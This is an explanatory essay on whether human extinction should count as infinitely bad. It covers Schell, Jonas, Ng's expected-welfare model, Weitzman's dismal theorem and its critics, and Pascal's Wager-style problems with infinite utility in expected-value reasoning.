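# Treating human extinction as infinitely bad, and what this means for long-run planning

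## What it means to call extinction infinitely bad

Some writers on ethics hold that human extinction would be infinitely bad, so bad that no finite benefit could justify any risk of it. Extinction here means the end of the human species with no successors that carry on what people value in it. The claim does not cover a collapse, such as a war that killed billions but left a few million survivors. The subject involves both moral philosophy, which covers what extinction would destroy, and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It also matters in practice because many large projects, from nuclear power to genetic engineering, might slightly change humanity's chances of survival.

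The American writer Jonathan Schell made a well-known statement of the claim in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book on nuclear war. He reviewed the evidence on fallout, climate and the ozone layer and concluded that a full-scale nuclear war could end the species, though not that it would. The war might never come, the two sides might hold weapons back, the damage might be moderate, or the biosphere might recover, but he thought none of this should affect what people do. He argued that the risk may be fractional but the stake is infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that "we have no right to gamble" and that a mere possibility of extinction calls for the same response as a certainty.

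His reason is that every other risk threatens something within human life, while extinction would end human life itself. When a country loses a war, it loses one purpose among many, and people remain who can regret the loss and try something else. Extinction would leave no one to have purposes. Usefulness, justice, beauty and the common good are standards for comparing things within human life, and each presupposes people, so none of them can measure what humanity as a whole is worth. Sacrificing the species for one of the goods it contains would destroy that good too.

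This is a serious argument, but it does not clearly support treating extinction as infinitely bad. Infinity is a size, and Schell maintains that humanity's worth has no size. He calls mankind "measureless" and even denies that one can say "in any simple or unqualified sense" that the end of the world is bad. We cannot multiply a worth by a probability if we cannot measure it. The house analogy also covers less than he needs. It is absurd to burn a house down to redecorate it, but it can be reasonable to accept a small risk of the same fire, as plenty of sensible people have done by letting a painter strip the window frames with a blowtorch. Schell himself introduced the infinite stake as "a mathematical analogy", and perhaps readers should treat it as one.

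Brian Martin, an early critic and a member of the peace movement, argued in *The fate of extinction arguments* (1983) that nothing in Schell's sources made extinction more than a remote possibility. Nuclear explosions harm the ozone layer mainly when the fireball reaches the stratosphere, which takes about a megaton, and both superpowers were switching to smaller warheads. Schell imagined a 10,000-megaton attack on the United States, but Martin put the entire Soviet arsenal at about 7,500 megatons. In a worst case, Martin expected some 500 million direct deaths, conceivably several hundred million more from the breakdown of farming and trade, and about four billion survivors. He knew of a 1982 calculation that smoke from burning cities and forests could block most sunlight for months, and took it to mean lost harvests and regional famine.

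If Schell's arithmetic is right, a remote possibility of an infinite loss weighs as much as a likely one, and only proof that the danger is zero could count against his argument. That is a reason to be suspicious of the arithmetic. Martin granted that extraordinary efforts to prevent extinction would be reasonable, but complained that the plea for them "doesn't answer the question of what to do". He suspected that biological warfare, genetic engineering and some ecological changes were greater extinction threats than nuclear war, though he admitted he had studied them less. People with limited time and money have to choose which of these dangers to work on, and giving each one infinite weight doesn't help them choose.

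### A rule instead of a number

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, the philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar conclusion through the rule that neither the existence nor the "essence of man as a whole" may ever become "a stake in the hazards of action" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). His grounds are metaphysical, not religious. According to Young's *Hans Jonas*, he holds that nature itself strives toward conscious life, that this striving makes conscious life good in itself, and that the first principle of ethics is therefore never to put human existence at stake.

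Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, presents Jonas's reasoning as a kind of bet: the possible loss is infinite and the possible winnings are generally finite, so well-grounded fears should take priority over hopes that are no less well grounded. Jonas derives from this a prohibition on acts, which people can follow without calculating anything. The prohibition can also exclude what Jonas calls "mere fearful fantasies", whereas a calculation with an infinite loss has to include every fantasy whose probability is above zero. But a flat prohibition offers no guidance when every available course puts humanity at risk to some degree.

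One can accept the prohibition without believing in infinite value. Rendall thinks the loss from extinction would be enormous but finite. He defends Jonas's rule as a practical policy, arguing that people who weighed each such gamble separately would take some of them too lightly, so they do better to rule them out in advance. He would confine the rule to the few dangers with a well-understood mechanism, such as runaway climate change and thermonuclear war. Jonas applied the rule more widely, because he wanted to protect the human "essence" as well as human existence and counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats. His version therefore comes closer to forbidding everything.

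Schell, too, cares about which acts are permissible, not only about the outcome. He rejects the idea that preventing extinction would justify crimes, because if survival justified any means, "any means short of human extinction can be countenanced". A person who put an infinite loss into a calculation would have trouble agreeing with him, because every crime short of extinction would be a finite loss.

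### Utility and expected value

Decision theorists make these comparisons with utility, a number that represents how good an outcome is, for use in comparing risky options. The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Rendall has an example about fire insurance that shows how it works. One adviser tells a homeowner that the house has a one-in-10,000 chance of burning down this year, and another puts the chance at one in 1,000. The homeowner thinks the first adviser 60 percent likely to be right and the second 40 percent. The overall chance of a fire is then

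0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046.

Suppose the policy costs $200, its payout after a fire would be worth $500,000, and each dollar counts as one unit of utility. The policy's expected value is 0.00046 × 500,000 = 230 units, more than its cost, so the homeowner should buy it even though the house will almost certainly not burn. If the probability of a fire were half as large, the policy would be worth only 115 units, and the homeowner should not buy it.

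If we replace the fire with extinction and the $500,000 with an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite whether the probability is 0.00046 or one in a billion. It therefore makes no difference which adviser is right, and any finite premium is worth paying.

### Three claims under one word

"Infinitely bad" can refer to at least three different claims, which support different choices. For example, a government might have to choose between two energy programs. The modest program adds 10 units of utility and carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. The ambitious program adds 500 units and carries a two-in-a-million chance.

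Taken literally, calling extinction infinitely bad means assigning it a utility of minus infinity when calculating expected value. Both programs then have an expected value of minus infinity, so they come out equal even though one is twice as dangerous as the other.

Lexical priority means ranking options first by their probability of extinction and using other values only to break exact ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. The modest program ranks higher because its extinction risk is lower, and it would still rank higher if the ambitious one offered 500 trillion units or if the two risks differed by only one part in a trillion. This rule uses no infinite numbers, and the probabilities still affect the ranking.

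Large finite disvalue means giving extinction a very large negative utility, −*L*, that other gains could in principle outweigh. The ambitious program adds 490 units of gain and a one-in-a-million chance of losing *L*, so it is better if *L* is below about 490 million. Someone who sets *L* at a trillion will prefer the modest program unless the extra gain exceeds about a million units.

Schell's statement that possible and certain extinction are morally the same fits literal infinite disvalue, but not lexical priority, on which certain extinction is far worse than a slight chance of it. Yet a large enough finite loss would also be reason to treat the danger as unlike any other and act at once, which is much of what he wants from his readers.

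Calling extinction infinitely bad could also mean either that extinction itself has infinite negative utility or that the future it prevents has infinite positive utility. Schell asks his readers to imagine a substance that sterilizes everyone on Earth but does no other harm, so that the species dies out without anyone's life being shortened. Apart from the last generation's disappointment, whatever is bad about this case must be the absence of the people who would have lived later. On that view, extinction itself has a utility of zero, since nobody is left for things to go badly for, and the lost future is infinitely good.

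When the values are finite, the distinction does not matter. Rating survival at 0 and extinction at −*L* leads to the same choices as rating survival at *L* and extinction at 0, because only the gap between them counts. With infinite values, the two versions can lead to different choices. If extinction is minus infinity, an option with the slightest chance of extinction is as bad as certain extinction. But if extinction is zero and the future is plus infinity, an option with the slightest chance of survival is as good as certain survival, because a fraction of infinity is still infinity. Schell's line about fractions can therefore support recklessness as easily as caution. The first version also requires a reason to think that the end of humanity is itself an infinitely terrible state, while the second requires a reason to expect an infinitely valuable future.

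"Infinite" is also different from "unbounded". A scale of losses is unbounded if, for any given figure, some possible loss exceeds it. Every loss on the scale can still be finite, just as every whole number is finite even though there is no largest one. On such a scale, the loss from extinction grows without limit as the future humanity might have had gets longer and larger, but it is always finite. A gamble over such losses can still have an infinite expected loss. For example, if there is a one-in-two chance of losing 2 units, a one-in-four chance of losing 4, a one-in-eight chance of losing 8 and so on without end, each possible loss adds one unit to the expected loss.

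These ideas are easy to confuse. When the economist Martin Weitzman wrote that runaway climate change might bring "unlimited downside exposure", some readers took him to mean that its costs could be infinite. Rendall thinks he was making the milder and more plausible claim that the costs could be so large that improbable disasters should dominate the decision.

### Very cautious or extremely cautious

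The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1991), in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious on measures that may involve our destruction?*, considers projects such as nuclear power stations, which promise a certain gain but may slightly lower humanity's chances of survival. A very cautious society will accept some extinction risk if the gain is large enough, while an extremely cautious one will refuse anything that may reduce its chances of survival, however large the finite gain. Ng equates the value of survival with expected welfare, which is the welfare of each future period weighted by the probability that humanity lasts that long. If expected welfare is infinite, extreme caution is rational. Ng argues that physical and biological limits keep it finite, so he recommends being very cautious rather than extremely cautious.

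Whether extinction is infinitely or only finitely bad determines whether it matters how much people care about future generations. Most people care about them somewhat less than about themselves, and Ng represents this by supposing that the present generation would give up one unit of its own welfare for *N* units of future welfare, where *N* is more than one. If the future is worth a finite amount, a high *N* makes people more willing to take risks with it. If the future is worth an infinite amount, dividing by *N* leaves it infinite, so unless a generation is completely indifferent to its descendants, it must avoid risks to their existence as strictly as one that cares about them fully.

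Extreme caution also has a problem, because doing nothing has its own dangers. Ng notes that nobody can rule out a fatal collision with an object from space. A society that rejected every risky invention would still face natural risks from asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and might have rejected inventions that could protect it. No plan has zero risk, so a society that puts survival first has to look for the plan with the lowest risk.

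One plan, retreat, is a deliberate, lasting return to an earlier level of technology to lower anthropogenic risk, the risk from what people make or do. The opposite plan, expansion, is to found settlements beyond Earth that could survive without it. If survival comes first, the choice between them depends on which is safer.

Schell thought that neither disarmament nor settling space could permanently remove the danger of nuclear weapons. He imagined a world council that destroys every warhead, then the factories that make warheads, then the factories that make those factories, and finally the blueprints. Each step would delay rearmament by months or at most a few decades, because people who still knew the physics could build it all again. Space settlers, he thought, would take the same knowledge and destructive habits with them. But Schell was looking for a permanent cure. A planner who seeks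 the lowest achievable risk still has to ask how much each course would reduce it, and for how long.

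## Two arguments that the loss would be infinite

An infinite loss from extinction would give planners a reason to put survival ahead of everything else, and so to rank retreat and expansion by survival alone. Schell asserted that the loss would be infinite but did not derive it. Economists have developed two arguments that might support the claim. The first is based on adding up the welfare of a future that could go on forever. The second is that there is no limit to how badly off people can become.

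### Adding up an endless future

Individuals die, but a society can go on replacing its members. If every year of its existence contains some positive amount of welfare, an endless run of years contains an infinite amount. Ng rejects this reasoning because nobody can be certain that the run is endless. The sun will eventually run out of heat, and humanity may not last that long. He uses expected welfare (EW) instead:

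EW = ∫ P(t) W(t) dt, taken from now to infinity.

Here P(t) is the probability of surviving until time *t*, and W(t) is the total welfare of everyone alive at that time. Ng supposes that the survival probability falls at a constant rate *r* and that welfare grows at a constant rate *i*. With P₀ and W₀ as the starting values, the integral comes to

P₀W₀ / (*r* − *i*)

when *r* is greater than *i*. When *i* is greater than *r*, welfare grows faster than the chance of enjoying it shrinks, and the integral is infinite.

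Ng guesses that *r* is about 0.01 percent a year. If welfare does not grow, the future is then worth 10,000 years of present welfare. Growth of 0.005 percent a year raises that to 20,000 years, and growth of 0.009 percent raises it to 100,000. At 0.01 percent, the total becomes infinite.

Actual growth looked much faster than any of these figures. When Ng wrote, the world's population was growing by more than 1 percent a year, and income per head was rising too. An *r* that high would mean humanity had less than a 37 percent chance of lasting another century. So *i* seemed to be far above *r*, which would make expected welfare infinite.

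Ng's answer is "an emphatic 'no!'", because growth cannot stay above *r* forever. A population that grew by 1 percent a year for 20,000 years would multiply by about 10⁸⁶. Human bodies would then need more mass than exists within 20,000 light-years, the farthest anyone could have traveled by that time. Waiting longer does not help, because the population would grow faster than the mass within reach. If people spread out at the speed of light and matter is spread fairly evenly through space, doubling the time doubles the radius they can reach and multiplies the available mass by eight. Between year 10,000 and year 20,000, the population would multiply by about 10⁴³.

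Slower growth only postpones the problem, because a population growing at any constant rate eventually outgrows the reachable mass, which increases with the cube of time. At 0.001 percent a year, the population would multiply by about 22,000 between year one million and year two million, while the reachable mass would again multiply by eight.

Welfare could also grow because each person becomes happier. Ng replies that a human brain can enjoy only so much, whatever its surroundings. Genetic engineering might raise the limit, even a trillionfold, but he thinks a brain must be a certain size to support a given level of experience. Past some point, more happiness would require bigger brains, which the same shortage of mass would limit.

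This last step is the least secure. Ng supports it by noting that natural selection tends to eliminate unnecessary brain tissue. But selection favors survival and reproduction, so a brain that is efficient at those might still be bad at producing happiness. He accepts that some improvement is possible there but judges that it must have a limit. It probably does, though nobody has measured how much welfare a kilogram of matter can support.

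Ng considers what would follow if he were wrong about this and re-engineered people could have infinite expected welfare. Society would then have to be extremely cautious about everything except re-engineering, one of the more alarming technologies on his list. It could accept some risk there because the possible gain would also be infinite.

### When nobody knows the risk

If mass keeps welfare from growing faster than the cube of time, the integral is finite for every positive *r*. If welfare equals *t*³, for example, the integral is 6/*r*⁴. Halving *r* makes it 16 times as large, so its value depends heavily on a number that Ng could only guess.

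*How bad would human extinction be?*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, combines different paths for extinction risk with different paths for the value of the future to make 20 scenarios. In some, the risk declines over time, and in others humanity passes through one or more unusually dangerous periods. The value of each year may grow with the cube of time, for example, or rise and then level off. In all 20, the value of an effort to reduce the risk is finite even if the universe lasts forever. Rethink Priorities concludes that giving one of these scenarios a minuscule credence is not enough to make it overwhelm the others.

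The totals are finite because the risk never approaches zero and the value does not grow exponentially forever. A lasting risk of one in 10,000 a year leaves less than one chance in 10⁴³ of surviving another million years, so the distant future contributes almost nothing to the sum. Someone who thinks a long-lived civilization is possible will want to consider lower risks, and a list of 20 scenarios cannot cover all of them.

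Suppose a person is unsure which constant risk humanity faces, and divides her credence like this:

| Annual extinction risk | Credence | Expected years of survival at that risk | Contribution to the overall expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1/2 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1/4 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 1/8 | 4,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1/16 | 8,000 | 500 |

If she continues the pattern without end, each row adds another 500 years to her overall expectation, which is therefore infinite, even though every row has a positive risk and a finite expected future. This happens even if welfare never grows.

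A much simpler set of opinions than hers has the same effect. Suppose someone treats every possible extinction risk per century, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. The probability of surviving *n* centuries is then 1/(*n* + 1). Humanity has only an even chance of surviving the first century, but the expected number of centuries it survives is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. This happens because a small share of the possible risks are so close to zero that humanity would survive for an extremely long time.

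Growth makes the problem worse. If welfare rises with the cube of time, the expected total is finite only if credence falls by a factor of more than 16 each time the annual risk is halved. It is hard to see what evidence could support that pattern over one in which credence falls slightly more slowly. Humans have existed for a few hundred thousand years, which is too short a time to distinguish an annual risk of one in 10 billion from one in 20 billion.

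A firm limit on the total welfare the universe could contain would keep expected welfare finite. If no possible future is worth more than some amount *X*, the average across those futures cannot be worth more than *X* either, however low the risk of extinction. Ng appeals to such a limit when he says that the second law of thermodynamics guarantees an end to life in a finite universe. But he admits that no one can be sure whether the universe is finite, and anyone who shares that doubt has no guarantee that expected welfare is finite.

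Ng therefore shows less than his emphatic "no" suggests. He gives good reasons to expect a finite total once the risk is fixed, but they don't apply to a person who is unsure about both the risk and the ultimate limits. Her infinite expectation still gives her little reason to refuse every risk, because it depends on how she spreads her credence over possibilities so remote that no observation bears on them.

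### Welfare without a floor

The other argument starts with consumption, the goods and services that people use, which economists often take as a measure of how well off a society is. A common way to convert consumption, C, into utility is the function

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η).

The number η (eta) determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 2, the utility function simplifies to −1/C, where C is consumption. We can set today's consumption to 1, which makes today's utility −1. The minus sign doesn't affect the argument, because only differences in utility matter. If consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, utility falls to −10, and if it falls to a hundredth, utility falls to −100. Utility goes to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, and the same is true for any η above 1. When η is below 1, utility has a lower limit. For example, if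 η is one-half, utility is twice the square root of consumption, so it is zero when consumption is zero.

One argument is that extinction means zero consumption, so its utility is minus infinity. This only restates a property of the formula. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, made a subtler argument, the "dismal theorem", which produces an infinite expected loss without assigning any probability to zero consumption.

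Weitzman asks how far below today's level consumption might be in about two centuries. He works with the logarithm of consumption, so that equal steps down are equal proportional losses. Suppose the possible outcomes follow a bell curve of known width. A bell curve has thin tails, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls very fast as the outcome gets more extreme. Enormous losses are then so improbable that the expected loss is finite.

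Nobody knows how wide the curve is. Weitzman's example is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He used 22 published studies, and an allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, to estimate a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". The uncertainty was part of his point, since people have no experience of such temperatures from which to learn the probabilities.

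Someone who does not know the width has to average over many bell curves, some narrow and some wide. Nearly all of the probability far from the center comes from the wide curves, even if those are improbable. The average therefore has a fat tail, in which probabilities fall off only as a power of distance, such as 1/*x*¹⁰. More observations raise the exponent and make the tail slimmer, but it stays fat after any finite number of them.

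The loss grows exponentially over the same distance. If η is 2 and the logarithm of consumption falls by *x*, utility falls to −*e*ˣ. To see which effect is stronger, we can multiply *e*ˣ by 1/*x*¹⁰ and ignore the constants. The product is about 0.000002 at *x* = 10 and 0.00005 at *x* = 20, but it is 22 at *x* = 40 and more than 10²³ at *x* = 100. An analyst who stopped at 20 would think the tail was negligible. The expected loss over the whole tail is infinite, even though every outcome in it leaves some consumption and has a finite utility.

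Weitzman's theorem is about a price, the amount of consumption people today should give up to provide one extra, guaranteed unit in the future. It shows that this price can grow without limit. When η is above 1, his assumptions make the expected loss infinite too. When η is between 0 and 1, the price is still infinite if nothing limits the fall in consumption, even though zero consumption is only finitely bad, so an infinite price is not evidence of an infinite loss.

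At *x* = 40, far out in the tail, consumption is about four billion-billionths of its present level. If the world now consumes roughly $100 trillion worth of goods and services a year, all of humanity would be sharing less than a tenth of a cent a year. Everyone would have died long before that, but the infinite sum depends on people continuing to live, and getting worse off, as consumption falls even further.

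### A price on civilization

Weitzman dealt with this by setting a minimum level of consumption, D, which stands for "death". Once consumption falls below D, the loss stops growing. To choose D, he used the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they spend $10 million in total and can expect to save one life, so they value a statistical life at $10 million.

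Weitzman took the usual estimates to be around 100 times a person's annual consumption. With η at 2, D is then about 1 percent of present consumption. The end of civilization should presumably count for more than one person's death, so he also tried a value of 1,000, which lowers D to about 0.1 percent. He described the quantity he needed as something like "the value of statistical civilization as we know it". However large that value is, it is finite, and the expected loss is finite too.

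He gives an example with a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. At a value of 1,000, people should be willing to give up about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid it. At a value of 100, the sacrifice falls to about a third. If the value stays at 1,000 but the probability is only one in a million, the sacrifice is about 0.1 percent, so with a finite loss people can again tell a serious danger from a remote one.

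Weitzman thought the difficulty remained even with the floor. The answer was now finite, but it depended heavily on a number that nobody knew to within a factor of ten. He made the same complaint about analysts who cut off the tail at a convenient point. That complaint applies even if the sum is finite, and Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

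His practical judgments don't need it either. He thought climate change was more worrying than asteroids because records of orbits and past collisions tell us a good deal about the chance of an impact, while nobody has warmed a planet this quickly before. This sensible distinction disappears in the theorem without a floor, where any finite amount of evidence still leaves an infinite expectation.

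### Objections to the theorem

The climate economist William Nordhaus thought the infinite result came from Weitzman's particular assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) tests this with a simpler model, in which the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to C raised to the power *k*, so a lower *k* means a fatter tail. Expected utility is finite whenever *k* + 2 is greater than η. The expected loss is therefore finite if *k* is 1.5 and η is 2.5, but infinite if *k* is 1 and η is 3.5. Both cases have fat tails, so a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite.

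Nordhaus and Weitzman reach different results partly because Nordhaus applies the fat tail to consumption itself, while Weitzman applies it to the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total ruin far more probable. Neither choice is obviously the correct description of what people know about the next two centuries.

Nordhaus also questions the utility function. In his example, an asteroid might reduce consumption to zero, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, people should pay the $10 trillion whether the probability is one in ten billion or 10 to the power of minus one million. He finds this unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be prohibitively expensive. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

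That objection is reasonable, but it shows only what people do. Someone who believes extinction is infinitely bad could answer that societies are wrong to tolerate such risks. But she would need a reason for that belief, and the utility function isn't one. Economists use it because it is convenient for comparing ordinary levels of consumption, and its behavior at zero consumption is a by-product of that choice.

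Nordhaus's evidence about the tail itself is weaker. He used ice-core records covering 400,000 years to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming. Weitzman had already replied to such arguments that a limit on temperature does not limit the damage from warming. Nordhaus also examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found that severe declines were common, but that their tail was too thin to produce the infinite result at normal values of η. However, those countries had neighbors that could trade with them and send aid, and humanity as a whole does not, so a record of national disasters is weak evidence about a global one.

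Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews these criticisms and others, including one about the infinite price. Several economists had pointed out that if people would pay any price for the first tiny unit of guaranteed future consumption, it follows only that they should set aside more than a tiny amount. Once they have saved a reasonable sum, people in the future are no longer at risk of having nothing, and the price of further insurance becomes finite.

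Millner replies that nobody can send consumption two centuries into the future with certainty. Cutting emissions only changes the odds, and if the distribution of outcomes still has a fat enough tail, the expected loss is still infinite. In one of his examples, consumption and the probability density of extreme warming both fall in inverse proportion to the square of the warming. Expected welfare is then infinitely negative if η is above 1.5, which is not unusual. But on that damage curve, consumption falls to a billionth of its present level only when warming reaches tens of thousands of degrees, so this argument also assumes that people are alive in conditions no one could survive.

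Millner agrees with the criticism of the utility function and shows that a more general family of functions can keep expected welfare finite even with fat tails. But he adds that even if every individual's utility has a floor, a social ranking that combines their preferences may not, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate it. Choosing a better function for each person therefore doesn't guarantee a finite loss for society.

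He also notes that Weitzman and his critics leave out changes in population and in effect judge a society by the average welfare of its members. This is a serious gap when the subject is extinction. Average welfare may fall a long way as a population shrinks and grows more desperate, but it is undefined when nobody is left. The function therefore describes how bad it is to live on almost nothing, but not how bad it is for no one to be alive.

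### Finite catastrophe and infinite expectation

In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" over endless infinitely bad possibilities. Rendall, who quotes the warning, thinks this danger arises only if the losses are literally infinite. Pascal could promise infinite happiness because he was writing about heaven, but Rendall considers extinction a finite loss, so he thinks precaution can still work.

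Rendall's example is a choice between cutting emissions and increasing them. Either policy could conceivably end in permanent ruin, since deep cuts might cause a depression that brings militarist governments to power and leads to nuclear war. If ruin is infinitely bad, the two policies look equally terrible. If it is finitely bad, the much higher probability of ruin from increasing emissions can make a very strong case for cutting them. Rendall mostly assumes that the loss is finite, without trying to prove it. Ng's limits on mass and happiness give that assumption some support but don't resolve the uncertainty about *r*.

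But even an infinite expectation would not make extinction an infinitely bad outcome. Someone who spreads her credence over ever lower risks can be sure that humanity will last for a finite time and enjoy a finite amount of welfare, because every risk she considers is above zero. Only the average across those possibilities is infinite. If humanity died out tomorrow, the future it lost would have been finite. In Weitzman's model without a floor, extinction has zero probability, and the infinite loss comes entirely from outcomes with survivors. Once he adds the floor, the loss from the end of civilization is finite. Neither argument gives a reason to assign extinction a value of minus infinity in an expected-value sum.

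## What an infinite loss does to expected-value reasoning

Giving extinction a utility of minus infinity does not ensure that survival always comes first, even if someone chooses the number only for that purpose. Suppose a government must choose among policies A, B and C, which carry extinction risks of 20 percent, 1 percent and 0.001 percent. The riskier policies bring larger benefits if humanity survives.

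| Policy | Extinction risk | Benefit if humanity survives | Expected value if extinction is −1,000,000 | Expected value if extinction is −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 500 | −199,600 | −∞ |
| B | 1% | 300 | −9,703 | −∞ |
| C | 0.001% | 100 | about 90 | −∞ |

If extinction is a loss of a million units, C is clearly the best policy. If the loss is infinite, all three policies tie, as the two energy programs did, even though A is 20,000 times as likely as C to end the species.

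The last column follows from the usual rules for calculating with infinity, which the philosopher Paul Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, sets out. Multiplying minus infinity by any positive number gives minus infinity, and so does adding any finite number to it. For policy A, the sum is

0.2 × (−∞) + 0.8 × 500 = −∞.

Even a policy of deliberately sterilizing everyone on Earth would score no worse.

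The one exception would be a policy with no extinction risk at all. By convention, infinity multiplied by zero is zero, so that policy would have a finite expected value and would beat all the others. But no such policy exists. Ng's fatal object from space could arrive under any government. Many philosophers also hold that a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions, a requirement known as regularity, which Alan Hájek discusses in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003). Extinction is not a contradiction under any policy, so every policy has an expected value of minus infinity. People who treat extinction as infinitely bad in order to protect survival therefore cannot use expected value to decide which policy protects it best.

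Finite benefits also make no difference to the sum. If policy C also eliminated malaria, with no effect on the extinction risk, its expected value would still be minus infinity. Meacham's *Too Much of a Good Thing* gives a version of this problem with infinite positive utility. Only three people exist: you, Sad Susie and Happy Hannah. You can give Susie some chocolate, which would raise her utility from 1 to 2. Hannah's utility is infinite, so total utility is infinite whether or not Susie gets the chocolate, and a person who maximizes the total has no reason to give it to her.

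### When the sum has no answer

The problem gets worse if some outcome is infinitely good. Ng considered whether re-engineered people could have infinite expected welfare, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions "supreme pleasure machines". If policy C has any chance of leading to such a future, its expected value includes both plus infinity and minus infinity, and the sum is undefined.

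We can't solve this by letting the two infinities cancel to zero, because the answer would then depend on the order of the arithmetic. Adding 1 to infinity leaves infinity, so (∞ + 1) − ∞ would be zero, but cancelling the infinities first gives 1. An undefined value is also a worse problem than a tie. An official can use some other consideration to choose between tied policies, but if their values are undefined, she can't even say that they are equally good.

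*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) shows that this problem also affects people who don't think extinction is infinitely bad. According to modern cosmology, the universe may contain infinitely many people, some happy and some miserable. The good and the bad in such a universe each add up to an infinite amount, and nothing we do changes either total. If we give this kind of universe any probability above zero, we can no longer compare actions by their expected value. Bostrom argues that we should reject an ethical theory on which causing another holocaust is no worse than preventing one.

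A defender of infinite disvalue could therefore reply that infinities cause problems for everyone who adds up value. That may be so, but Bostrom's infinities come from evidence about the size of the universe, whereas giving extinction a utility of minus infinity is a choice. People who dislike the consequences of that choice can use a different number.

### Pascal's Wager and the coin toss

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal made the best-known argument from an infinite utility. If God exists, people who "wager for God", by living in a way that fosters belief, gain an infinitely happy life. Every other outcome has a finite value. Let *p* be the probability that God exists and *f* the value of a religious life if God does not. The expected value of wagering for God is then

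*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f* = ∞,

while the expected value of wagering against God is finite. Pascal concluded that a rational person must wager for God, however small *p* is, provided it is above zero.

Hájek develops an objection by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, which works even if we grant all of Pascal's assumptions. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, which decision theorists call a mixed strategy. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this strategy has the same expected value as wagering for God outright. The same is true if you wager for God only if a die lands on six, or only if your lottery ticket wins next week.

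The same is true of plans that have nothing to do with God. A person who goes out for a beer instead of thinking about the wager might still end up religious, and so might a committed devil worshipper. Each has some chance of the infinite prize, so each has infinite expected value. Hájek concludes that if we treat infinite utility in this simple way, every action is equally good and practical reasoning is useless. Pascal's argument seems powerful because it doesn't depend on the exact probability that God exists, but for the same reason it doesn't depend on how likely a person is to wager for God.

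Mixed strategies cause a similar problem with extinction, where the infinite outcome is the worst one instead of the best. Tossing a coin to choose between A and C is no worse than choosing C. The problem would affect even a policy with no extinction risk, if someone invented one. A government that adopted it might lose the next election, and its successor might switch to policy A, so the decision to adopt the safe policy would also have an expected value of minus infinity.

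George Schlesinger proposed a tie-breaker for Pascal's case: when several actions have an infinite expected value, choose the one most likely to win the prize. Bartha agrees that a 99.9999 percent chance of an infinite prize is obviously better than a 0.0001 percent chance, but he thinks the principle looks ad hoc unless it belongs to a wider theory of preference. Applied to extinction, Schlesinger's principle favors C, as any sensible rule should. But it amounts to a lexical rule, because it compares the probabilities directly and the expected values play no part in the choice.

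### How a small credence takes over

These problems also affect people who think the infinite view is almost certainly false. Suppose a planner is 99.9 percent confident that extinction would be a loss of a million units and gives only 0.1 percent credence to the view that it would be an infinite loss. If she averages the two views, the value of policy C is

0.999 × 90 + 0.001 × (−∞) = −∞.

She gets the same result for A and B. The view she thinks is nearly certain clearly favors C, but it has no effect on the total. Reducing her credence in the infinite view to one in a billion would not change this.

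If she breaks the tie by choosing the lowest extinction risk, she gets C back, but a view she mostly rejects now determines all her choices. She would have to give up a cure for cancer to reduce the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion. This is a form of fanaticism, letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh any sure moderate gain. Bostrom uses the same word for the implausible results of giving infinite goods priority over all finite ones. Fanaticism can also arise when the values are huge but finite, though the probabilities then still affect the answer.

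She could avoid this by giving the infinite view zero credence. Some philosophers, including Jeffrey, find infinite utility suspect. But someone who is merely unconvinced by the view can hardly claim to know it is impossible.

Bostrom describes an easier solution for Pascal's Wager. If most people would decline the wager after thinking about it, perhaps they don't want heaven infinitely much. This solution works if rational choice depends on a person's own preferences. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know how bad extinction really is, because her preferences could be mistaken.

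The averaging is easier to question. It assumes that both moral views measure value on the same scale, so that we can multiply each view's values by our credence in that view and add the results. A person who doubts this can refuse to let a view dominate just because it assigns the largest number. She then needs another way to act under moral uncertainty, and treating extinction as infinitely bad doesn't provide one.

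### The same mistake in conservation

Environmental ethicists have had a similar argument about nature. Some propose giving a forest or species infinite value, so that no amount of money could justify destroying it. In *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable*, Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010) argue that infinite values would cripple conservation, though they sympathize with the motive, which they take to be a sense that protecting nature is a non-negotiable duty.

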